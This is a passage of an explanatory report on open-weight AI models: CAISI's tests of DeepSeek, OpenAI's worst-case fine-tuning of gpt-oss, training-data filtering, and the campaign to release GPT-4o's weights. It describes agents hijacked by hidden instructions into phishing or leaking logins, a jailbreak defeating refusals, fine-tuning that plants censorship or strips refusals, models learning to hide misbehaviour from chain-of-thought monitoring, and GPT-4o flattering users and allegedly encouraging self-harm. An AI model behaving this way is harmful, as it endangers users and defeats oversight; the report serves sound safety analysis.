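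CAISI reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. It also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, finding that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average for similar performance (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025).

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or handed over login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing refusals, compared with 8% for the American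 models. If a well-known trick already defeats nearly all of a model's refusals, removing them by fine-tuning adds little risk.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though that ratio doesn't show how often either group did so. In a later test with more questions, NIST put R1-0528's agreement with party talking points at about 26% in Chinese.

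CAISI could have run most of these tests through a programming interface, since they only require sending prompts to a model, but the weights were still useful. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models itself. This rules out DeepSeek's server filters as the source of the political answers. It also makes the security comparison less even, because the developers of GPT-5 and Opus 4 can add protections on their own servers that the bare weights lack. However, a company that downloads R1 and adds no protections does face the risks that CAISI measured.

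Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as dangerous. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political hit piece. He makes uncensored language models, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his objections are reasonable. CAISI relied partly on private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot repeat, although keeping the questions private also prevents developers from training on them. Hartford also objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and he noted that users who run the weights themselves send no data to China, unlike users of DeepSeek's app.

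Hartford's other objections fail. He says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but gpt-oss was among the four American models, though he is right that Llama and Mistral were missing. NIST's summary has no separate security figures for gpt-oss, so it doesn't settle whether the weaknesses are particular to DeepSeek or common among open models. He suggests that people run R1 with a network monitor to see that it sends nothing. That would rebut a claim that the files contain spyware, but NIST's summary contains no such claim. It would not protect someone who connects R1 to an email account, because a hijacked agent can leak data even from a computer in the user's own office. Hartford also writes that DeepSeek made it possible to recreate R1 from scratch, but nobody can do that exactly without the training data.

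CAISI's most striking figure was still being cited when it was nine months old. In *Red Lines*, a think-tank report on the risks of Chinese AI, Remler (2026) told policymakers that "DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. By then DeepSeek had released newer models, which CAISI has assessed separately. The weights of R1-0528 are still available, so anyone can repeat a hijacking test on it with public tasks, but readers of a policy summary are unlikely to do so.

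### Checking DeepSeek's own account

Outsiders also wanted to know whether DeepSeek had made R1 the way it said it had. Within days of the release, engineers at Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing open models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing data and training code in public. They published large sets of worked solutions generated with R1 and used them to train small models that reason in a similar way. This supports DeepSeek's claim that a small model can learn to reason from R1's output, but it doesn't confirm how DeepSeek trained the full R1 or what that cost. The weights helped mainly because the team could generate as many examples as it could afford.

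In September 2025, *Nature* published a paper on R1, thought to be the first about a major language model to go through peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety, and to describe the model in less human terms. The supplementary material also gave R1's training cost for the first time. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported it as about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

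Reviewers obtained these disclosures without relying on the weights. DeepSeek wanted the paper published, which gave the reviewers influence over the company that people who download a model don't have. The review process had limits, though. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a published commentary that objected to the paper's opaque account of the training data, the difficulty of reproducing the work and the limited safety tests. Outsiders also can't work out the cost from the weights, so they still depend on DeepSeek's figures.

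The weights alone do not show whether DeepSeek trained its model on the output of OpenAI's models. A White House adviser said there was substantial evidence that it had. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of V3's initial training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Either account could explain any resemblance between R1's answers and ChatGPT's, so an outsider would have to search the training data to find out more.

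### Looking inside R1

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of language models, needed R1's weights for the work in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, which presents two sparse autoencoders for the full model. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents, such as a topic or a step in an argument. If they strengthen the feature and the model's behaviour changes as expected, they have evidence that the feature helps cause that behaviour.

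Goodfire published two autoencoders for R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. It said that R1 seemed qualitatively different inside from models that do not reason, and that steering it took new methods. Goodfire acknowledges on the download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, that most independent researchers would struggle to run a model as large as R1, so it also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. People can study these without running R1.

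Other researchers have studied smaller models from the R1 series. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) identified features connected with reasoning, showed that amplifying them made a model reason more, and found that they appeared only after the reasoning training. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared one of the distilled models with the Qwen model DeepSeek started from. Anyone can download both of those models, whereas no version of Grok can be downloaded along with the model it was trained from.

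These studies aimed to explain how models reason, not to find concealed behaviour in R1. Such a search would be hard even for someone with full access. CrowdStrike found its effect ten months after the release by guessing which words might matter, and it acknowledged that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. It would have missed any trigger not among its 121 wordings.

Naseh and colleagues showed that adding such a behaviour takes little training. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores hardly fell, so a tester who ran only those benchmarks would have missed the change. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political topics, and questions about any of those might have revealed it.

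### Copies already downloaded

By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 about 10.9 million times, according to CGTN. None of the findings obliges DeepSeek to repair those copies, and it has no way to reach them. Casper and colleagues contrast this with a closed model. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively, OpenAI restored the earlier version on its servers. Anyone who built a product on the January version of R1 has to replace the model themselves, with R1-0528 or Perplexity's R1-1776. R1-1776 would deal with the censored answers, but Perplexity didn't train it to write safer code or resist hijacking.

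## gpt-oss: OpenAI's return to open weights and its test for worst-case misuse

Less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the company's highest priority. In February 2025 he asked his followers on X whether OpenAI should open a model about as good as o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, or the best model that would fit on a phone. The first option narrowly won. At the end of March OpenAI promised an open-weight model within months and invited developers to feedback sessions.

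Voters could choose the model's size but not how much OpenAI would publish about it. That suited people who mainly wanted a free model to build on.

Altman postponed the release in June. OpenAI delayed it again in July for more safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. The company published two models, together called gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025.

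### The release and OpenAI's reasons for it

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two reasoning models with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. OpenAI stored most of the weights at just over four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes. The larger model beat o3-mini on OpenAI's main tests and came close to o4-mini, o3-mini's successor, so it exceeded what people who voted for the first option had asked for.

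OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a usage policy. It did not publish the training data, which it describes only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. gpt-oss is therefore open-weight but not fully open.

OpenAI did help researchers by not penalising gpt-oss for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought. It had found that a model penalised this way could learn to hide such thoughts and misbehave anyway. It also wanted outsiders to be able to study whether reading a model's reasoning is a good way to catch misbehaviour. The reasoning can therefore contain invented or offensive material, and OpenAI tells developers to filter it before showing it to users.

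OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) gives the company's reasons for the release, some of them practical. Individuals, charities and companies could adapt the models and run them on their own computers, and governments whose data must stay inside the country could use them without a foreign cloud service.

OpenAI also gave geopolitical reasons. It argued that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards that others follow, and that strong open models would give "swing states" an incentive to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". It did not name China, but the three open-weight models it compared gpt-oss with in its safety tests were all Chinese.

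The practical reasons are more convincing than the one about values. A government that dislikes gpt-oss's answers can retrain it, as Perplexity retrained R1. If many countries build on American models, American companies may gain influence, but nobody who uses the weights has to keep the norms OpenAI trained into them.

Unlike Musk, OpenAI did not present its release as an answer to charges of secrecy.

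### How the worst-case test worked

Developers of earlier open models often estimated the danger of a release by the share of harmful requests the model refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI point out that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will change the weights before making such requests. They therefore attacked gpt-oss-120b themselves before its release.

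OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars, who could not afford to train a comparable model from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, using relevant problems and tools such as a web browser. OpenAI described the procedure only in outline and did not release the altered models.

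OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High" capability under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also wanted to know the marginal risk of gpt-oss, meaning whether it would be noticeably more dangerous than the best open models already available.

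For the first question, the main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. For the second question, the comparison was with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

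### What OpenAI measured

In biology, the authors ran four main tests:

| Test | What the model had to do | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write detailed answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline, and about level with all three open rivals |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that normally require laboratory experience or contacts in the field | One point above o3, and about level with Kimi K2 |
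| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Below o3 and the experts, and slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose failed experiments from 52 procedures that are not available online | Below o3 and the experts, but clearly above the open rivals |

The first row shows why testing refusals reveals little about an open model. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it declined to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than the experts.

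The last row is the most awkward result for OpenAI. The other benchmarks partly test knowledge that may have been in the models' training data, whereas specialists with doctorates wrote these procedures from their own laboratory work. gpt-oss also had its clearest lead over existing open models on this test. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but conclude that it doesn't significantly advance the frontier.

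SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

Fine-tuning improved the model much less in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on that test rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. OpenAI also tested both models on five simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a whole operation, and neither completed any of them without help.

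The training had little to fix because the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It failed for other reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. It thought that this many tries might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The paper compared gpt-oss only with o3 on these tasks, so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than other open models.

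OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. That finding and the small gap between gpt-oss and the other open models in biology contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that it had not fine-tuned. It argues that this difference makes its conclusion safer, because if another model matches gpt-oss without the same fine-tuning, gpt-oss adds little to what attackers already have. This reasoning is sound for the tests where another model did match gpt-oss.

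A larger uncertainty is how long the result will hold. OpenAI measured what a skilled team could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and admits that its training sets were small and its tools fairly basic. People who downloaded the model can keep trying with better data and methods invented since the test. OpenAI cannot withdraw the model, even if a later test gives a worse result.

### What the reviewers asked for

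OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method before publication. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

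Some of these changes were to the experiment. OpenAI added training data on correcting laboratory procedures, built a new test with questions the model could not have seen, replaced an outdated virology test, and tried a more elaborate way of running the model on the cybersecurity tasks. Other changes were to the reporting, such as separating the questions a model refused from those it got wrong.

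OpenAI explains why it declined the other three urgent requests:

- It did not apply the more elaborate set-up to every test, because it expected little improvement.
- It kept ProtocolQA among the tests that count towards the High threshold. A reviewer had wanted to drop it as an imperfect imitation of real laboratory work, but OpenAI thought this would leave a gap.
- It did not estimate how far an open model could help an attacker by answering the questions that a closed model refuses. OpenAI said its closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in these tests, so the calculation would reveal little.

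The third answer is reasonable for the tests, but the reviewer was concerned about real attacks, where closed models would refuse more often. OpenAI does not list the other eight recommendations it declined.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI decided to release the weights under its own framework, without external oversight. The outside reviewers had some influence on the evidence because they improved the test, but they had no say over the release.

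### What happened after the release

Versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared within days, and Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of them. This is consistent with OpenAI's assessment, which assumed that attackers would remove the refusals. The company removed them itself and judged the model by what it could do afterwards. But the model's good scores on ordinary refusal tests don't matter to anyone who wants to misuse it, because they can use an altered version.

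OpenAI also started a public red-teaming contest, with a $500,000 prize fund, in which people attacked the smaller model to find new flaws. Entrants could run the model on their own machines as often as they liked. The contest covered the released model's behaviour, such as deceiving users or cheating on a task, so it did not check OpenAI's conclusion about deliberate fine-tuning for harm.

Other outsiders used the weights to learn about the training data, which OpenAI had kept private. Every token in a model's vocabulary has its own row of weights, and training affects that row differently depending on whether the token occurs in the data. They inferred from these rows that OpenAI's data had included phrases from Chinese spam and adult websites. They could not have learned this from a chat window alone, but they would need the data itself to confirm it or to find out how much such text it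 contained.

Casper and colleagues report more than three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. They describe gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model they know of whose developer had reported a worst-case fine-tuning test before release.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A worst-case test measures danger but does not reduce it, and refusal training gives no lasting protection once the weights are public. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which suppresses particular knowledge in a finished model, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed it by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples.

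Another approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. An attacker then has to teach it that material, which should be harder than recovering knowledge that is still in the weights.

OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss. It reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biological text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained on the full biology collections. They trained the refusals out of o4-mini too, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. They suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by adding biological text back. But they also list restoring the filtered documents as something that might have made their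 own attack stronger.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, so that they could compare models that differed only in their data and safeguards. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program looked for words from a list of technical terms connected with biological threats. It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the collection.
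2. A small language model, trained on documents that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Even with both stages, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. A model can score well on the standard set without that knowledge, since always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their scores on unrelated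 subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not weaken the filter's effect either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a trained model's internal activations on dangerous topics.

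The study has several limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and many models can now search the web. (The authors note that a person could run the same search.) Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.
- The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a patient attacker could easily continue. The authors think that good training text might be the real obstacle, since the harmless research collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make.
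- The models were small and had no training as chatbots. The authors do not know how well filtering would work on a much larger one.
- Filtering seems to suit precise scientific knowledge better than general behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text did not reliably make a model less toxic.

Cybersecurity poses a further problem, because the same skill in finding security holes can be used to repair them or to exploit them. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones.

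A 2026 follow-up asked whether a developer could strengthen filtering by also training the model against the removed text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about one billion weights. They removed the most medical fifth of the data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they then took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In simplified form, that step is

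$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\ell$ is the model's prediction error on the medical text, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest, $\eta$ is the usual size of a training step, and $c$ makes the step larger or smaller. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus, because it reduces the error.

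The researchers counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed before the model matched an unfiltered one at predicting such text. In the smallest models, their method tripled the number compared with filtering alone. In the largest, it raised the number about twentyfold, from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. The models also got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to preserve.

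Two million tokens is still very little text, about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. These figures cannot be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer difficult questions correctly. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, which it may learn to do long before it can answer such questions.

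Filtering is the most promising of these safeguards, but in November 2025 Bengio and colleagues still considered methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature. A developer who publishes a highly capable model today therefore relies mainly on the claim that the model is not dangerous enough to matter.

### Can each release justify the next?

Part of OpenAI's case was that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than models people could already download. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard can rise with each release. If each new open model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little. But after ten releases the best open model scores 20 points higher, and no developer has had to justify the whole increase.

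The baseline for gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI first compared it mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. OpenAI added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 to the comparison after they came out, and only then confirmed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. Once published, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

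Marginal risk should not be the only test, but it is still worth measuring, because withholding gpt-oss would do little to stop an attacker who can download Kimi K2.

OpenAI also asked whether the fine-tuned model reached High, a threshold that doesn't rise when a competitor publishes a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually push capabilities to high or critical levels without any single large step. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

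That reply is enough to defend the gpt-oss release if one trusts OpenAI's measurements. It is weaker as a general answer, because OpenAI set the threshold and can change it, and a fixed limit at one company doesn't restrain a competitor that has none. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some cases, access only for verified users.

The question was close to becoming practical in 2025. The month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace. Under OpenAI's absolute test, such a model would need safeguards that still work after publication, even if others had already released many similar models.

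## GPT-4o: a public demand for weights that OpenAI has not met

On 7 August 2025, two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT and made GPT-5 the default model. Many people liked GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech, much better than gpt-oss. It had come out in May 2024, and Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many asked Altman for the old model during a question session on Reddit. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

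The campaign began as an attempt to keep a service running. Some members later asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so that no company could take the model away again.

### What users had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, from 381 accounts, between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, about 27% described an attachment to it as a companion, and 6% did both. One user had given the chatbot a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others said it had calmed them or helped them through depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese and English, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

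These people had lost a daily source of comfort or help overnight, and they had reason to be upset, whatever one thinks of chatbots as companions.

Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model used the language of rights and consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share reached 51.6% among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those. Posts about lost choice did not contain significantly more language of grief or betrayal. This distinction helps to explain the later demand for weights, because bringing GPT-4o back may satisfy users who simply miss it but will not satisfy those who object to OpenAI's power to remove it.

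### From keeping the service to publishing the weights

In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with another model when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026), OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that retiring it would free computing capacity for newer models. Campaigners disputed the percentage because free users could not select GPT-4o. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) put ChatGPT's user base at about 800 million. If that is the right base, 0.1% is about 800,000 people a day. The movement also complained in the release that Altman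 had promised "plenty of notice" in August and that users had received 15 days.

OpenAI went ahead, and on 17 February it also closed chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave developers the same version as ChatGPT through the programming interface (API). It kept some older versions available to developers, but National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that critics found the remaining model worse at conversation. Supporters held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices in late February, and in May they marked the second anniversary of the model's release with a video in Times Square, as TechRadar's *OpenAI a tourné la page GPT-4o* describes.

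The largest petition, *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. It asks OpenAI to keep offering the model in ChatGPT and the API, and does not ask for the weights. Three smaller petitions do:

- *Open Source GPT-4o*, which dates from 23 August 2025, had 1,966 signatures in May 2026. It asks for an open licence so that people can run the model locally.
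- *Save GPT-4o*, from February 2026, had 463 signatures in May and 472 in October. It would accept a licence limited to non-commercial research.
- *Preserve Legacy GPT Models* had 255 signatures in May. It asks for GPT-5.1 as well as GPT-4o, and for the tests OpenAI used to evaluate them.

These three together have about a ninth as many signatures as the petition to keep the service, and some people may have signed more than one of them.

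Wu found a similar imbalance on X. Of 61,846 posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, 27,560 made a clear demand. The largest group, 12,748 posts, wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. Another 11,613 asked it to restore or maintain access. Only 976 asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes requests for open weights but also requests that OpenAI just keep old versions. These figures are provisional because Wu sorted the posts with a language model and had not yet checked how it classified demands against human judgement, but the gap between 976 and 12,748 is large enough that it would remain even if many posts were misclassified.

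The demand for weights became better organised in 2026. The February press release asked for text-only weights for GPT-4o and the related GPT-4.1, along with renewed access and a public apology. In late July the opensource4o coalition, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0. If OpenAI was not ready to decide, it asked for at least a public promise not to delete the model. On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed a general policy of archiving retired models by publishing their weights. ITHome reports that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners.

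### The case for release

Many campaigners consider preservation a sufficient reason to release the weights. They say they built working habits, creative projects and relationships around GPT-4o, and that its successors are not equivalent. BlueBeba accused OpenAI of retiring the model as outdated while treating it as valuable enough to withhold forever. *Open Source GPT-4o* also cites xAI's publication of old Grok models as a precedent.

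Releasing GPT-4o's weights would preserve the model but not users' past conversations, which ChatGPT stores separately. People running a downloaded copy would have to supply their old chats themselves, and Jacqui Damore, who started *Open Source GPT-4o*, says her data export shrank from 1.76 gigabytes to 546 megabytes in two weeks.

The accessibility argument comes mainly from disabled and neurodivergent users, some of whom describe GPT-4o as an aid for organising their thoughts or calming down in a panic. Campaigners surveyed 604 people. Of those who used the model for accessibility, 79% said the automatic switching had made it harder or impossible to use, and 47% said their therapist viewed their use of it positively. The survey records a real difficulty with the replacement, but a survey run by a campaign cannot show how the model affects users in general. Damore's petition also suggests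 that removing the model may breach American disability law, though it cites no supporting ruling.

Most of these users could not run GPT-4o at home. The petition's guess is that the model has between 200 and 500 billion weights, so it would probably need a server like the one for Grok 2.5. Users would probably rely on a hosting company, which could also raise its prices or shut down, but unlike now, they could then take the same model to another host.

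The best argument about user control is that if OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, only the user's chosen host could replace the model halfway through a conversation, and a user who objected could switch to another host. The research argument is more modest. *Save GPT-4o* calls for letting people study human-AI interaction using the model that users became so attached to, which is difficult once the developer has switched it off.

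The coalition adds that release would be safe, because OpenAI's system card of August 2024 rated GPT-4o low in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. The coalition reports those three ratings correctly, but OpenAI rated the model medium in a fourth category, persuasion, because its text marginally crossed the threshold. Its voice stayed in the low range. Persuasion is arguably the most relevant of the four categories for a model that people want back because of the way it talks, though none of them covers emotional dependence.

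The ratings also predate the model the coalition wants, which Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Mar 2025)* dates to 27 March 2025. OpenAI made the ratings when it was offering a hosted service with its own safeguards. Still, the coalition has a reasonable point about biology and cybersecurity, where releasing GPT-4o would probably add little risk. OpenAI has since published gpt-oss, a newer reasoning model that would probably help an attacker more, and other developers have published stronger ones.

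### The case against release

The risks particular to GPT-4o concern its effect on users. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users and praise even plainly dangerous decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. If people had downloaded that version, some would have kept using it, and some might have preferred it.

Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. Tech Justice Law Project, which brought over half of the cases, says in its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) that a California judge allowed thirteen of them to proceed together. The plaintiffs claim that GPT-4o was a defective product, designed to flatter users and make them emotionally dependent. According to the statement, it persuaded young people that suicide was a solution to their problems and drew adults away from reality and the people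 who supported them. These are one side's allegations. The organisation called the model's withdrawal an important victory for the families, but publishing the weights would permanently undo it.

The families' accounts and those of users who say that GPT-4o helped them can both be true, because a chatbot that responds warmly and agrees readily may comfort one person and encourage another in a dangerous belief.

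It is harder to judge how much a release would add to this risk. Anyone can already fine-tune an open model to act as an affectionate companion, and Damore's group is preparing guides for building a substitute on existing open models. If those substitutes are nearly as good, publishing GPT-4o adds little danger, but there is also less need to publish it. Many campaigners say GPT-4o is irreplaceable, which is their strongest reason for wanting it. If they are right, its release would give the public something new, including whatever made it harmful to some users, and this weakens their claim that releasing it would be safe.

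OpenAI has not given any of this as a reason for withholding the weights. It has only given reasons for retiring the model, which are low use and the computing capacity it required. It has also described lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o, which suggests that it saw a problem with the older model. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote more bluntly that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post, and one employee's remark is not company policy.

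The Tech Justice Law Project believes that OpenAI retired the model to limit its legal liability ahead of a stock market listing. Damore thinks the company simply wants control. A commercial motive is also plausible, since OpenAI still charges developers for older versions of GPT-4o, and the weights might help competitors work out how it built the model. The lawsuits would make a release especially awkward, because OpenAI would be distributing a product that the plaintiffs call defective and would have no way to recall it. These explanations are all inferences, and OpenAI could confirm or rule out some of them by answering the petitions.

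### What researchers could learn from the weights

If OpenAI published the version the coalition wants, an expert in one of the lawsuits could take a disputed conversation, stop it just before a harmful reply, and have the model continue it a thousand times. That would show whether the reply was rare or typical. Researchers could look inside the model for features connected with flattery, as Goodfire looked for features of reasoning in R1, and see whether weakening them made the model more willing to disagree. Other teams could repeat the work years later on the same weights.

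Outsiders can do only part of this now. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models, without access to the weights, to test the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were colder. It concluded that the difference was not in empathy. But such work depends on which versions OpenAI still offers. Wu notes that the newest fixed version in the API dates from November 2024, before the March 2025 update and the flattering one in April. OpenAI had planned a fixed version with the March improvements but had not released one by August 2026. It has scheduled the original May 2024 version for shutdown on 23 October.

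Researchers could use published weights to study what GPT-4o tends to do, provided they had the right version. OpenAI changed the model several times, and ChatGPT added a system prompt, stored memories and, from September 2025, the automatic switching. An experiment on the March 2025 weights alone would not exactly reproduce what a particular person saw in another month.

The weights would also leave out much of the evidence that matters to the lawsuits. They contain no usable record of who talked to the model or for how long, so researchers would still need chat logs to find out how often conversations went wrong. The weights also wouldn't show what OpenAI's own experiments found before the April update, or why the company chose to launch it. The Tech Justice Law Project says it has uncovered through its lawsuits that OpenAI knew from the beginning that GPT-4o was particularly dangerous.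 Any proof of this would have to come from emails, test reports and testimony, which a court can order a company to produce.

Most of the campaigners who want weights are not asking for those records. BlueBeba's proposal explicitly excludes the training data, the training process, OpenAI's internal tools and its later-stage training methods. He compares this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe. These exclusions make the request easier for OpenAI to grant, but granting it would do little for the people who asked the company, in 12,748 posts, to account for its decisions. *Preserve Legacy GPT Models* comes closer to meeting that demand because it requests OpenAI's tests, which outsiders could use to check what the company had measured and missed.

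### Keeping the weights without publishing them

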